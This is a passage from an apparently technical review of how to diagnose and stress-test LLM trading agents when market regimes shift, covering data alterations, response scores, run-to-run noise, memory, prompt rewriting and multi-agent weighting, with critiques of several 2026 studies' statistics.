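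In the ablation, fine-tuning on plain questions alone made the loss in falling markets almost three times as large, so the bias toward buying probably comes from the questions or their answers. Adding the reordered and altered copies raised exposure from 0.96 to 1.70, added 21 points in rising markets and took away 8 in falling ones. Pan and Liew had sampled the market questions roughly evenly across regimes, so balanced sampling was not enough to prevent the bias. A useful next step would be to count how many correct answers recommend buying.

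Accuracy on the questions rose from 58% before fine-tuning to 82% with the full method, while the loss in falling markets grew from 5% to 22%, so measuring accuracy didn't reveal the weakness. Pan and Liew argue that, among their fine-tuned versions, higher accuracy went with higher overall returns of 1.36%, 3.07% and 7.64%. But the regime results for the plain version average 4.50%, not 1.36%. With that correction, the return falls from 4.50% to 3.07% and then rises to 7.64% as accuracy increases.

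Claude Sonnet 4.5 made money in both rising and falling markets, which may reflect skill at timing, memory of past outcomes, or both. Memory is possible because the price data runs from 2010 to 2025 and a sample market description names the stock. The paper states that the episodes don't overlap with each other, but not that they are separate from the market data behind the training questions. The experiment in *Profit Mirage* showed that fine-tuning can store past outcomes, so some of the fine-tuned model's gains could also come from memory.

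### Matching symptoms to tests

The table lists a test for each part that may have failed. Each test should run in both the old and new regimes, with the same dates and seeds for every version.

| Part that may have failed | Typical symptom | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's news scores | The information coefficient falls in the new regime | Recalculate the coefficient there; swap in another LLM's scores or shuffled ones |
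| Prompt | Good results in the month used to choose it, poor results in the next | Compare it with the original prompt on months that played no part in the choice |
| Trading network | The coefficient holds up, but returns fall or drawdowns grow | Give the same scores to a fixed rule, or retrain only the network |
| Input scaling | Inputs go beyond the training range or hit a cap | Count such days; rerun them with a wider cap |
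| Reward | The agent keeps buying whatever the market does | Calculate the reward for always buying and always selling; retrain with only the reward changed |
| Fine-tuned LLM weights | Larger gains in one regime and larger losses in another | Put back the original weights and keep everything else the same |
| Simulator or cost model | Profits depend on one assumption about prices or costs | Replay the same orders with different fill prices and costs |

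## Changing the market data on purpose

Finding the part of an agent that fails requires results from at least two kinds of market, and there have been few changes from one kind to another. Since 2000 the S&P 500 has fallen 20% or more from a record high only four times, in declines that began in 2000, 2007, 2020 and 2022. All four came before the knowledge cutoffs of current models. Several market conditions also changed at once during each decline. In 2022 inflation, interest rates and volatility all rose, so an agent that lost money that year may have mishandled any of them.

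A developer can get more evidence by changing one condition in the data, by a known amount on a known day, and running the agent again. *Profit Mirage* altered inputs to look for memorization, whereas a stress test shows whether the agent changes its positions by the right amount.

### Five alterations

The simplest change is to reuse the worst days on record. In 120 consecutive trading days from a past crisis, a 20-day block can start on any of 101 dates. Three blocks in random order make a 60-day series, so about a million series are possible. The developer uses the same dates for every stock, rebuilds prices from the returns and recalculates every indicator. *The Price of Thought* (2026) resamples blocks of 5, 10 and 20 days to judge statistical significance, but in a stress test the agent has to trade each new series.

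If the developer puts a turbulent stretch of market data right after a calm one, the change has an exact date, so the developer can measure how long the agent takes to respond. To join the two, the developer applies the turbulent days' returns starting from the last calm price. The test should allow for some delay, because an agent that relies on the 20-day volatility measure described earlier can't identify turbulence until about eight days after it starts. Reversing the order of the stretches tests whether the agent buys again once the market calms down.

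To scale volatility by a factor k, the developer stretches each day's distance from the average:

new return = average + k × (old return − average).

With an average daily return of 0.05% and k = 2, a return of −1.95% becomes −3.95%. The average stays the same, but the portfolio grows more slowly because compounded growth is roughly the average minus half the variance. If the daily standard deviation rises from 1% to 2%, growth falls from about 12% to 8% a year. The developer therefore has to recalculate buy-and-hold on the altered data too.

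To change how closely stocks move together, the developer splits each stock's return into a market part, m, and a part specific to the stock, e. With both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a stock with volatility σ gets

new return = average + σ × (√ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × e),

where ρ is the desired correlation between any two stocks. Take 20 stocks in equal amounts, each with a volatility of 30%. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the portfolio's volatility from 17% to 27%, although no single stock has become more volatile. An agent that judges stocks one at a time would miss this. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, found this weakness in a test with 51 US stocks. An LLM justified large positions in closely related stocks company by company, and separate risk software had to cut them.

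Trading costs are the easiest condition to change. An agent that trades 40 times its portfolio's value a year pays 4% of the portfolio a year at 0.10% per trade and 12% at 0.30%. Applying the higher cost to the agent's recorded orders shows how much of the profit depends on low trading costs. Stating the new cost in the prompt and rerunning the agent shows whether it trades less.

| Alteration | What it preserves | What it makes unrealistic |
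|---|---|---|
| Resample crisis blocks | Real daily moves; stocks falling together | No day is worse than the worst on record; long declines and recoveries break up |
| Join calm and turbulent stretches | Real market behavior within each stretch | The change comes without warning; company accounts jump between years |
| Scale volatility | Order of days; correlations | Correlations and costs stay at calm levels; a volatility index has to be scaled to match |
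| Change correlations | Each stock's average return and volatility | Every pair of stocks is equally related, whatever their businesses |
| Change costs | All prices and news | Costs rise without the turbulence that usually raises them |

### News that no longer fits the prices

If a developer doubles the price volatility in data from a calm month, the headlines still describe a calm month. An agent that keeps its positions may be ignoring the prices or reasonably relying on the news.

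Mismatched headlines can change an agent's positions, which are what a stress test measures, even when they have little effect on its returns. In Wang's tests with two models, agents earned as much with no headlines, or with another stock's headlines, as with the correct ones. But all five models that traded more than a few times tended to buy the stocks with the most positive news. The news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days, so trading on the wrong news cost them little.

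The cleanest design removes the news from both the original run and the altered one. A second pair of runs can include headlines that an LLM has rewritten to fit the new prices. However, these headlines can reveal the expected response, for example by mentioning panic selling.

Altered data can also reveal leaks in the simulator. Wang replaced every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then replayed the model's recorded replies. If the agent's inputs up to that day change, the simulator is using later data. When the chosen days were decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted. When they were at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. The volatility formula above can also leak later data if its average comes from the whole series.

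### Simulated markets

Resampled prices don't react to the agent's trades, and they come only from days that have already happened. A simulated market avoids both limits, but its results depend on the assumptions built into it.

Xue generated 120 artificial markets with different levels of volatility, extreme moves, sudden jumps and trends. The agent in this test followed fixed rules and used no LLM. It beat buy-and-hold by 15.3 percentage points on average. Its advantage was least certain in the 30 markets with crisis-level volatility, where its lead was 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to 14.4.

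The agent did much worse on real prices. From May 2021 to May 2026 it returned 13.6% on the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether, while buy-and-hold returned 14.3%. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.51, compared with 7.70 in the main artificial markets. Trends in the artificial prices probably explain much of this gap. Momentum signals alone earned 42.6% on the artificial prices, about the same as the full agent's 42.3%. A high score in a simulated market may therefore mean only that the agent suits the program that generated the prices.

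*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which traders' orders set the price. The researchers can switch on the causes of a crash in stages, including lasting price impact, market makers who offer to trade less, and forced sales by indebted investors. An LLM acts as a policymaker and chooses between making indebted investors sell early and placing a large standing offer to buy. The simulator then runs both choices with the same random draws and calculates exactly how much worse the chosen one was. Historical data don't allow this comparison because they contain no outcomes for actions that nobody took.

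In 24 new markets, one model's average regret fell from 8.9 to 3.8 when it could first experiment on a copy of the market. A more realistic copy, in which traders' strategies evolved, had no clear further benefit. A developer can pair tests of a trading agent in the same way, by running the calm and turbulent versions of the market with identical random draws.

Simulators can also learn from real trading data. *TradeFM* (2026) describes one in which researchers insert an unusually large order into past market conditions and follow the resulting prices.

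### A score for the response

Knowing that an agent sold some stock after volatility rose is of little use without knowing how much it should have sold. The developer can work this out from the agent's risk rule. Suppose the rule is to keep the portfolio's volatility at 12%. When stocks have a volatility of 15%, the agent holds 80% in stocks. If their volatility doubles to 30%, the rule requires 40%. The response score is

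change the agent made ÷ change the rule required.

An agent that moves from 80% to 74% has moved 6 of the required 40 percentage points, so its score is 15%. A score of zero means the agent did not respond, a negative score means it bought when it should have sold, and a score above 100% means it sold too much.

The score depends on the rule, so the developer should choose the rule before running the test. For example, the formula used earlier to weigh return against risk cuts the best position to a quarter of its size when volatility doubles. That formula would require 20% in stocks, so the same move would score 10%.

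Even the score of 15% is uncertain, because identical runs of an LLM agent can end with different holdings. If the standard deviation of those holdings is 5 percentage points, the difference between one calm run and one turbulent run has a standard error of 5 × √2 = 7.1 points. A move of 6 points is smaller than this, so the agent may not have responded at all. But the move was 34 points less than required, nearly five standard errors, so even one pair of runs shows that the agent did far too little. Detecting a true move of 6 points with 80% power would take about 11 runs of each version.

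The developer also needs a control series with new daily moves but the original volatility. An agent may trade just because a price path is unfamiliar, and this trading shouldn't count as a response to turbulence.

Wang's results show why scores above 100% matter. Adding a prompt rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 points on average, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. The rule could require a cut of at most 30 points, and only if the agent had all its money in stocks, so this agent cut more than it had to. The prompt also named the current market regime, so the result shows that the agent acts on an explicit rule, but not that it can recognize turbulence from prices.

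### Disagreement under identical conditions

Run-to-run noise varies so much between models that a developer has to measure it for each one. In Wang's study, the returns of two runs that differed only in their seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. *AlphaForgeBench* had six models choose each day in 2025 whether to buy, hold or sell Bitcoin, with five runs per model. Even at a temperature of 0, any two runs of Gemini 3 Pro chose the same action only 36% to 48% of the time. Random choices among three equally likely actions would match 33% of the time. One Gemini run lost nearly 50%, while others roughly broke even.

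Gemini 3 Flash looked much steadier, with 85% agreement, but it chose to hold about 80% of the time. Two unrelated sequences with that share of holds, and the rest split evenly between buying and selling, would agree on 66% of days by chance.

An agent can change its trade without changing its level of risk. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports a test that repeated each recorded market situation three times and required a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. The paper notes that several trades may fit the same strategy. For a volatility test, the share of money in stocks is therefore a better measure than which stocks the agent holds.

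Developers who run the model themselves can remove most of this noise. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) reports that a locally hosted model, set up to be deterministic, gave identical replies to identical prompts in over 99.8% of calls. Such a model may still be sensitive to trivial changes, so the developer should also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the stocks in the prompt.

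Results vary even more widely between models. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) tested several LLM agents under the same market conditions for Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia in early 2024. When agents invested their full allocation, four larger models returned about 30% on average, with maximum drawdowns of about 12%. Gemini 2.5 Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned less than 4%, with drawdowns below 2.5%. The agents also differed in how much they could invest per trade, so the models account for only part of the gap. These differences between agents don't measure the noise between repeated runs of one agent. A developer should compare each agent's response with its own behavior in a calm market, because a cautious model may hold few stocks before anything changes.

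TrustTrade tries to reduce the disagreement by having several LLMs research the same stock independently. It splits their reports into individual claims and groups claims that are similar in meaning and in any numbers they contain. Each group's score is

w × share of agents that support it + (1 − w) × average similarity within the group,

where w sets the balance between the two. The trading agent relies mainly on high-scoring groups.

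Adding this filter raised the average return from about 10% to 26%, but it also raised the maximum drawdown from about 3% to 8%. The return was a little over three times the drawdown in both cases, so the filter may simply have led the agent to hold more stock. In a test from January 1 to February 18, 2026, with decisions made as the news arrived, the combined system had steadier returns across the three stocks than single models. Seven weeks is too short to show how the system handles a regime change.

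The filter could also delay the response to such a change. If one agent in four notices that conditions have shifted, its claim starts with only 25% support. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues acknowledge that their method can suppress correct minority evidence, especially in fast-changing markets. Testers could measure any delay by running the single agent and the combined system on a joined series and comparing how long each takes to respond.

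### Electricity prices that rose after deployment

LLMs did much better in an experiment outside finance. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates households that sell spare solar power to their neighbors. A household can always trade with the utility instead, but the utility pays 10 cents per kWh and charges 20, so any price in between is better for both neighbors. An auction matches the highest bids with the lowest offers.

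The experiment compared three ways to bid. The first picks a random price between the utility's two prices. The second, a simple learning algorithm called ε-greedy, records the average reward from each price, usually repeats the best one and occasionally tries another. The third prompts GPT-5-mini for a bid with the utility's two prices and its own results from the last ten rounds.

Lotfi and colleagues then raised both utility prices by 7 cents, to 17 and 27 cents, without any further training. Before the change, the LLM and the learning algorithm performed about equally well. Afterward, the LLM's number of trades and gains stayed almost the same, while the learning algorithm did worse than random bidding.

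The learning algorithm failed because the prices it had learned were too low for the new limits. When every household used it, the market had settled at about 16.5 cents, below the new minimum of 17, so a buyer who kept bidding that price would rarely find a seller. The LLM's prompt stated the new limits, so it could bid between them immediately. This setup favors LLMs because they can use a written description of a change without retraining.

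But random bidding also held up, because it drew its prices from the new range. Access to the new limits therefore explains at least part of the LLM's advantage. A fairer comparison would use an algorithm that learns a position within the range instead of a fixed price. That algorithm could have adjusted without any new learning. The old price of 16.5 cents was 65% of the way from 10 to 20, so it could have moved to 23.5 cents, the same position between 17 and 27.

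An agent in a financial market isn't told the new range and has to infer from noisy returns that a signal has stopped working, which can take years of data. The electricity experiment also moved both limits by the same amount, so the best strategy within the range didn't change. For a bidder that observes the limits, this is covariate shift, which is easier to handle than concept shift.

In a simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and LLM agents traded toward the new value. The test is limited because the agents had accurate information about the gap between price and value, which investors in real markets lack.

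A strategy that works for one agent may change the market when many agents use it. When LLMs made all the bids in the electricity market, the price climbed from about 14 to 18 cents and was still rising when the simulation ended. Sellers kept asking for more because buyers still preferred those prices to the utility's.

A developer can test how much a trading agent depends on being told about a market change by running it twice on the same joined series, once with a sentence in the prompt stating that volatility has doubled. If the agent cuts its holdings only when the sentence is there, it has trouble detecting the change. If it doesn't cut them in either run, the problem is how it responds to the change.

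### Detecting turbulence without responding to it

*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman, 2026) scored these steps separately and found that the response worsened more than the detection did. The system it examined forecasts the prices of 20 US stocks. One network flags unusual markets, two others make forecasts for normal and unusual conditions, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning adjusts how the system combines them. None of these parts is an LLM. Three LLM judges read logs of five-day episodes from 2011 to 2016 and scored the system's decisions from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores from one judge, GPT 5.4, by the level of the VIX.

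| Behavior | VIX below 15 | 15 to 25 | 25 or above | Fall from lowest to highest VIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the regime | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Choosing the right forecasting network | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Adapting its settings | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Matching caution to volatility | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Keeping decisions consistent | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Recovering from errors | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

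In turbulent markets, the system still detected unusual conditions fairly well, but it often adjusted late or too little. Error recovery scores are hard to compare across markets because the judges gave a default score of 3 to calm episodes without significant errors.

Al Ridhawi and colleagues tested the judges by adding one fault at a time to the logs. When they set all the controller's adjustments to zero, the adaptation score fell by 1.9 points, while the other scores fell by 0.2 on average. This shows that the judges can identify an obvious fault. It is weaker evidence that they can tell how much caution is appropriate, and their scores agreed least on caution.

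Results from further training give some support to the diagnosis. Al Ridhawi and colleagues penalized the controller for low-scoring behavior, then tested it on data from 2017 to 2025. Forecast errors fell by 17.3% in volatile episodes and by 7.8% in calm ones. The overall behavior score also had a correlation of 0.72 with the Sharpe ratio over the next 20 days. That figure combines calm and turbulent markets, so it may partly reflect that scores and returns are both lower when volatility is high.

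The study shows how to find where a response is weak, but it isn't evidence about how LLMs trade. A developer could ask an LLM agent to estimate current volatility before each decision, then compare the estimate with the true volatility and the trade with the risk rule.

### Whether agents switch trading style as investors do

An agent responding to a new market may need to change its trading approach as well as the amount it invests. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested when agents switch between a technical style, based on prices and volumes, and a fundamental one, based on company accounts. Each of four models ran 32 agents that traded five US stocks through 2024. Every ten trading days, each agent reviewed its results and decided whether to change style. A second set of records tracked what each agent would have earned with the other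 style.

The study used prompts to give each of four traits from theories of investor behavior to half of the agents. It then scored how closely the agents' switching followed the theory and compared the scores of agents with and without each trait. It counted a p-value below 0.05 as a match.

| Trait | Expected behavior | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keep the current style after losses | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
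| Herding | Join the more popular style | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Sensitivity to relative wealth | Switch when the other style earns more | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Turn to company accounts when prices look wrong | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Only loss aversion matched the theory in all four models. The other three traits produced two matches in 12 tests, which is weak evidence because 12 independent tests of traits with no effect would produce at least two matches about 12% of the time. Agents that followed fixed rules matched the theory on all four traits, so the scores can detect the expected behavior. LLM agents without the traits matched it on none.

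Even the result for loss aversion is hard to interpret. The score averages how much an agent's return fell from one ten-day period to the next when it kept its style. A drop from a 5% gain to a 2% gain therefore counts, although the agent made money in both periods. An agent whose returns vary more can also score higher without being more reluctant to switch styles.

The study compares the agents with theories rather than records of real investors, and the S&P 500 rose strongly in 2024, so it provides little evidence about switching in a crisis. Still, the pattern would be bad for an agent in a changing market, because loss aversion favors keeping a style that has stopped working, while sensitivity to relative wealth favors replacing it. The developer could test this directly with a joined series in which the better style changes on a known date, measuring how many reviews pass before the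 agent switches and how much it loses by waiting.

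## Letting the agent adapt

A frozen agent can respond to a new market only in ways that its prompt, memory and weights already allow. Developers can instead let it change during the test by having an LLM rewrite its instructions, letting it store and reuse lessons, shifting money among several agents, or retraining its numerical parts on recent data. All four methods rely on recent results, which are mostly noise. The natural baseline is a copy of the agent that starts with the same prompt, memory and weights and never updates them.

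### Rewriting the instructions

*EvolveTrade* keeps the LLM and its tools fixed and updates only the prompt, in a three-step loop. Its trading agent divides money among 15 large US stocks and cash at each day's close, using price data, news searches and Python code.

1. The agent trades for five days while the system records its allocations, its reasons and the resulting returns.
2. A second LLM reads the records, looks for lines in the prompt that led to good or bad decisions, and rewrites the prompt.
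3. The agent trades with the new prompt for the next five days.

Each of the main tests lasts about 20 trading days, so only three rewrites can affect the result.

The argument for rewriting the prompt is based on how the agent behaved when the prompt was fixed. In a sideways month, a month with a fall and recovery, and a rising month, GPT-5-mini ran the same five calculations on at least 90% of days: Sharpe ratio, 20-day return, 60-day return, volatility and drawdown. It never calculated value at risk, an estimate of the loss on a very bad day, even during the fall. However, the fixed prompt requires three of the five calculations and suggests the other two by name, so the finding shows only that GPT-5-mini followed its instructions. It might still respond to market conditions if the prompt left the choice open.

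With rewriting, the agent began to calculate value at risk during the fall and trend indicators during the rise. These better-suited calculations did not reliably improve returns, which the table gives in percent.

| Model and month | Market | Fixed prompt, same tools | Rewritten prompt | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, January 2025 | Sideways | +3.30 | +5.10 | +4.11 |
| GPT-5-mini, April 2025 | Fall and recovery | −4.71 | −6.60 | −2.48 |
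| GPT-5-mini, September 2025 | Rising | +4.86 | +6.84 | +5.79 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, November 2025 | Falling | −2.24 | −1.07 | +0.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, February 2026 | Sideways | +2.29 | +2.92 | +0.23 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, April 2026 | Rising | +4.73 | +3.69 | +9.23 |

Rewriting the prompt beat keeping it fixed in four of the six months, and it was the best of the five LLM methods in three. Its average lead over the fixed prompt was 0.44 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.64, so the lead could easily be chance. More than half of the January lead came from one day, when Nvidia fell 17%. The agent with the rewritten prompt held 2.9% of its money in Nvidia, and the agent with the fixed prompt held 10.7%. For an agent without tools, rewriting the prompt lowered returns in five of the six months, by 0.68 percentage points a month on average.

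The rewritten agent held too much cash in both April failures. In April 2025 it held 27% in cash on average, compared with 17% for the fixed agent. Early losses may have led to cautious rules that were still in force when the market recovered. That explanation doesn't fit April 2026, when an S&P 500 fund gained 9.7% and the rewritten agent held 40% in cash.

Rewriting the prompt more often than every five days gave lower returns. Over the three GPT-5-mini months, the average return was 0.16% with daily rewrites, 0.97% with a rewrite every three days, 1.78% with one every five days and 1.54% with one every seven days. The fixed prompt averaged 1.15%, more than with rewrites every day or every three days.

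A 50-day test is weak evidence of whether the benefit lasts. From September 2 to November 10, 2025, the rewritten agent earned 10.6% and the fixed one earned 8.9%, a lead of 1.7 points. The lead was already 2.0 points in the separate September test, so the later rewrites seem to have added nothing.

### Lessons that limit both losses and gains

Adding memory changes what the agent reads before a decision without changing its standing instructions. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested memory with live prices and simulated money from April 13 to May 13, 2026. Five LLMs each ran two accounts that started with $10,000, and made decisions every four hours on trading six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks. The agent could search its saved lessons and add new ones in one account but had no memory in the other.

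| Model | Lessons stored | Return with memory | Return without | Maximum drawdown with memory | Maximum drawdown without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | +1.99% | +3.45% | 1.51% | 1.41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | +1.78% | −0.12% | 0.13% | 2.70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | +2.14% | +3.46% | 2.36% | 2.42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | +0.84% | −2.07% | 1.01% | 4.31% |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | +0.33% | +6.83% | 1.33% | 2.84% |

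On average, memory cut the maximum drawdown from 2.7% to 1.3% and the return from 2.3% to 1.4%. It also pulled returns toward zero, as would happen if the agents invested less. A developer can test this explanation by scaling the memory-free account down to the same average exposure and comparing the two accounts again.

The decision records show how saved lessons limited risk in sideways markets. On May 7 and 8, DeepSeek's agent retrieved a rule to wait for higher trading volume and kept $9,330 in cash, while the account without memory held cryptocurrencies that did poorly. On May 10, Grok's agent retrieved a rule to keep its position small when Bitcoin was near a price where earlier rises had stalled. The account without memory bought more Bitcoin before a pullback.

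Similar caution was costly in a rising market. Solana, a cryptocurrency, had gained about 10% in a week when Qwen3-Max started buying more of it on May 8 in its account without memory. That account grew from $10,504 to $10,758 by May 12. In the account with memory, the agent retrieved lessons about waiting out small losses and selling after sharp gains. It kept its position in Ether, another cryptocurrency, and the account gained only $31. About a third of the 6.5-point gap between the two accounts came from this episode. Neither lesson ruled out buying Solana, so memory may not have been the reason the agent didn't buy it.

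Zhao and colleagues ran each account only once, so luck may explain part of every gap between accounts. The test still shows a problem with lessons that never expire. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one lesson, which was not to buy cryptocurrencies near a recent high after a strong rise. As Bitcoin rose, so did its recent high, and the lesson kept applying. A developer can store the date and market regime with each lesson, count how often it has been right since, and delete it when its record gets worse.

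### Replacing a belief that has failed

Giannouris, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOIRA*, give the agent a rule for abandoning a belief. Their system trades pairs, which means buying one stock and betting against another whose price usually moves with it. Each day the LLM chooses which of the two to buy, or stays out. The system learns in three ways:

- After each day, it records what the chosen action earned and what the alternatives would have earned. It keeps the last three days of these records.
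- During training, the LLM proposes general trading principles. The system replays the training period with them and keeps them only if the total return rises. The principles then stay fixed during the test.
- Six checks add points to a score when the relationship between the two stocks weakens. A score of 5 or more counts as a break, and company news can worsen this verdict but not improve it. Every 23 trading days, the LLM chooses a new pair if a break has occurred since the last check. Otherwise it has to keep the old one.

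The 23-day schedule prevents hasty switches, but a pair that breaks just after a check remains the agent's only pair for about another month.

The ablation covers 75 trading days from February to May 2025. GPT-4.1-mini adjusted the sizes of its two positions to offset market exposure, while GPT-5.4-mini traded equal numbers of shares.

| Version | GPT-4.1-mini return | Maximum drawdown | GPT-5.4-mini return | Maximum drawdown |
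|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30.6% | 4.8% | 24.3% | 8.4% |
| No updates to principles | 23.4% | 10.4% | 2.7% | 19.2% |
| No replacement of pairs | 2.8% | 21.8% | 15.4% | 7.3% |

Replacing pairs mattered most for GPT-4.1-mini, and updating the principles mattered most for GPT-5.4-mini. The two setups used different models and different position sizes, so either could explain the difference.

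A longer test makes the gains look less reliable. From January 14, 2025 to March 31, 2026, the two setups returned 16.2% and 25.4%, with Sharpe ratios of only 0.61 and 0.83. That period includes the ablation's 75 days. If the agents had made the same trades on those days as in the ablation, GPT-4.1-mini would have lost 11% over the rest of the period and GPT-5.4-mini would have gained 1%. But the agents trained on different days before the long test than before the ablation, so they may have traded differently. In that case, the results depend heavily on when training starts.

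The replay check is also easy to pass by luck. The training period for the ablation had only 27 trading days. With daily volatility of 1%, the total return over 27 days has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points from chance alone, and the check accepts any improvement, however small. Scoring new principles on days that were not used to generate them would be stricter. Giannouris and colleagues also ran a test in a rising market, but they first retrained the principles on data from just before it. The returns of 8.4% and 6.2% therefore show that the procedure can work in another market, but they don't show that old principles remain useful there.

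### Retrieving similar past episodes

Instead of general lessons, an agent can retrieve particular trades made under similar conditions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making*, describe a system called META that does this. Each stored episode contains recent prices and volumes, the action, the outcome and a short reflection. META turns the current market into a list of numbers, z, and compares it with each stored list, zᵢ:

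similarity = (z · zᵢ) ÷ (length of z × length of zᵢ).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. META retrieves up to five episodes with a similarity of at least 0.7 and gives them to the LLM that makes the decision. After the trade, META adds the new episode to memory.

The evaluation used four-hour price data for oil futures, S&P 500 futures, Nasdaq-100 futures, a Nasdaq-100 fund and Bitcoin. Memory raised the share of correctly predicted price directions on all five assets, from 49% to 60% on average. The gain ranged from 3.5 points for oil to 22 points for Nasdaq futures. With memory, accuracy on any one asset varied by only 4 to 6 points among rising, falling, steady and suddenly changing markets. This breakdown by market type doesn't cover the version without memory, so it doesn't show that memory made the results stable.

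The random-guess baseline is a reason for caution. It should be right about direction half the time, but it scored between 40% and 49% on every asset. Either the test contained few decisions or the scoring favored some answers over others. The evaluation also left out trading costs.

Building the lists from numbers worked better than searching the agents' written reports. The reports all looked alike, with an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.64 to 0.70 for the numerical lists. But the similarity formula ignores size, so daily returns of −1%, −2% and +1% have a similarity of 1 with returns of −4%, −8% and +4%, although the second market is four times as volatile. A developer who uses this formula should also require similar volatility.

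Retrieval relies on similar conditions leading to similar returns, so it suits covariate shift. After a concept shift, the closest matches may be the most misleading, because they resemble current conditions but show outcomes that no longer follow from them. Xu and colleagues note that their similarity measure stays fixed as the market changes. Comparing the accuracy of old and recent matches would show when to stop using the old ones.

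### Shifting weight among several agents

A system with several agents can adapt by following the agents that have done well. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) combines three LLM agents that trade 13 crypto assets. One studies prices, another studies blockchain activity, and the third studies the economy and public sentiment. Each day the system creates seven portfolios: one from each agent, one from each pair and one from all three.

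It scores each portfolio's past returns, giving recent days more weight:

v = 0.4 × Sharpe ratio + 0.6 × annualized average return.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, then divides the credit for the joint result. For agent 1, it is

credit = v₁ ÷ 3 + (v₁₂ − v₂) ÷ 6 + (v₁₃ − v₃) ÷ 6 + (v₁₂₃ − v₂₃) ÷ 3.

Each term measures how much agent 1 adds to a group, starting from an empty one. The ablation provides numbers for an example.

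| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Price agent (1) | 1.54 | 47.5% |
| Blockchain agent (2) | 1.18 | 30.8% |
| Economy agent (3) | 0.83 | 40.9% |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1.34 | 35.2% |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 1.10 | 42.9% |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.98 | 31.8% |
| All three | 1.33 | 38.2% |
| Full system | 1.51 | 34.1% |
| Equal amounts of all 13 assets | 1.14 | 42.8% |

If the Sharpe ratio is the only score, the price agent's credit is 1.54 ÷ 3 + 0.16 ÷ 6 + 0.27 ÷ 6 + 0.35 ÷ 3 = 0.70. The other two agents get 0.46 and 0.17, and the three credits add up to the joint portfolio's Sharpe ratio of 1.33. The agents' shares are about 53%, 35% and 13%.

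Early credits are unreliable, so the system mixes each share with an equal weight:

weight = a × share + (1 − a) ÷ 3, where a = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 30).

After t = 10 days, a is 0.28, and after 100 days it is 0.96. The system then multiplies each weight by a number that depends on the market regime, using a label available on the day, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The multipliers for the price, blockchain and economy agents are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 in a strong rise, and 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 in a strong fall. In the example, the price agent would get 67% of the weight in a strong rise and 39% in a strong fall. The system builds the final portfolio mostly from the agents' own portfolios, with smaller contributions from the joint ones, and also applies several risk rules.

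From March 2023 to December 2025, the full system did not improve on the price agent's Sharpe ratio, but its drawdown was 13 points smaller. Discussion between agents didn't help, since every pair had a lower Sharpe ratio than its better member. The fairest test of the credit-based weights compared them with equal weights, keeping the seven portfolios and the risk rules fixed. The credit-based weights raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.137, with a gain in all five seeds. But the seeds share one market history. Even if the two versions' daily returns had a correlation of 0.99, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.08 from market luck.

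Trading costs removed much of the advantage. The system's annual turnover was 129 times the portfolio. At 0.10% per trade, its Sharpe ratio fell to 1.23, compared with 1.13 for equal holdings, so the lead shrank from 0.37 to 0.10. The system's average Sharpe ratio was 2.55 in rising markets, but 0.63 in falling ones and 0.45 in volatile ones without a clear trend, where holding Bitcoin had a ratio of 1.11.

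The method's weighting rule is likely to reward luck. It gives an agent 80% of the weight when that agent's Sharpe ratio over the last 30 days is at least 1.8 times the average of the other two agents' ratios. In a market that trades every day, a 30-day ratio has a standard error of √(365 ÷ 30) ≈ 3.5, so an agent can easily pass this threshold without being better than the others.

### How much old data to keep when retraining

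When developers retrain a trading network or a return-forecasting model, they have to choose how far back the data should go. A short window gives noisy estimates because it contains few days, while a long one includes data from before the market changed.

Suppose a developer estimates a signal's current average return from the last n days. The daily standard deviation is σ, and the true average changed by δ exactly m days ago. For a window at least m days long, and with independent returns, the mean squared error is

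σ² ÷ n + [δ × (n − m) ÷ n]².

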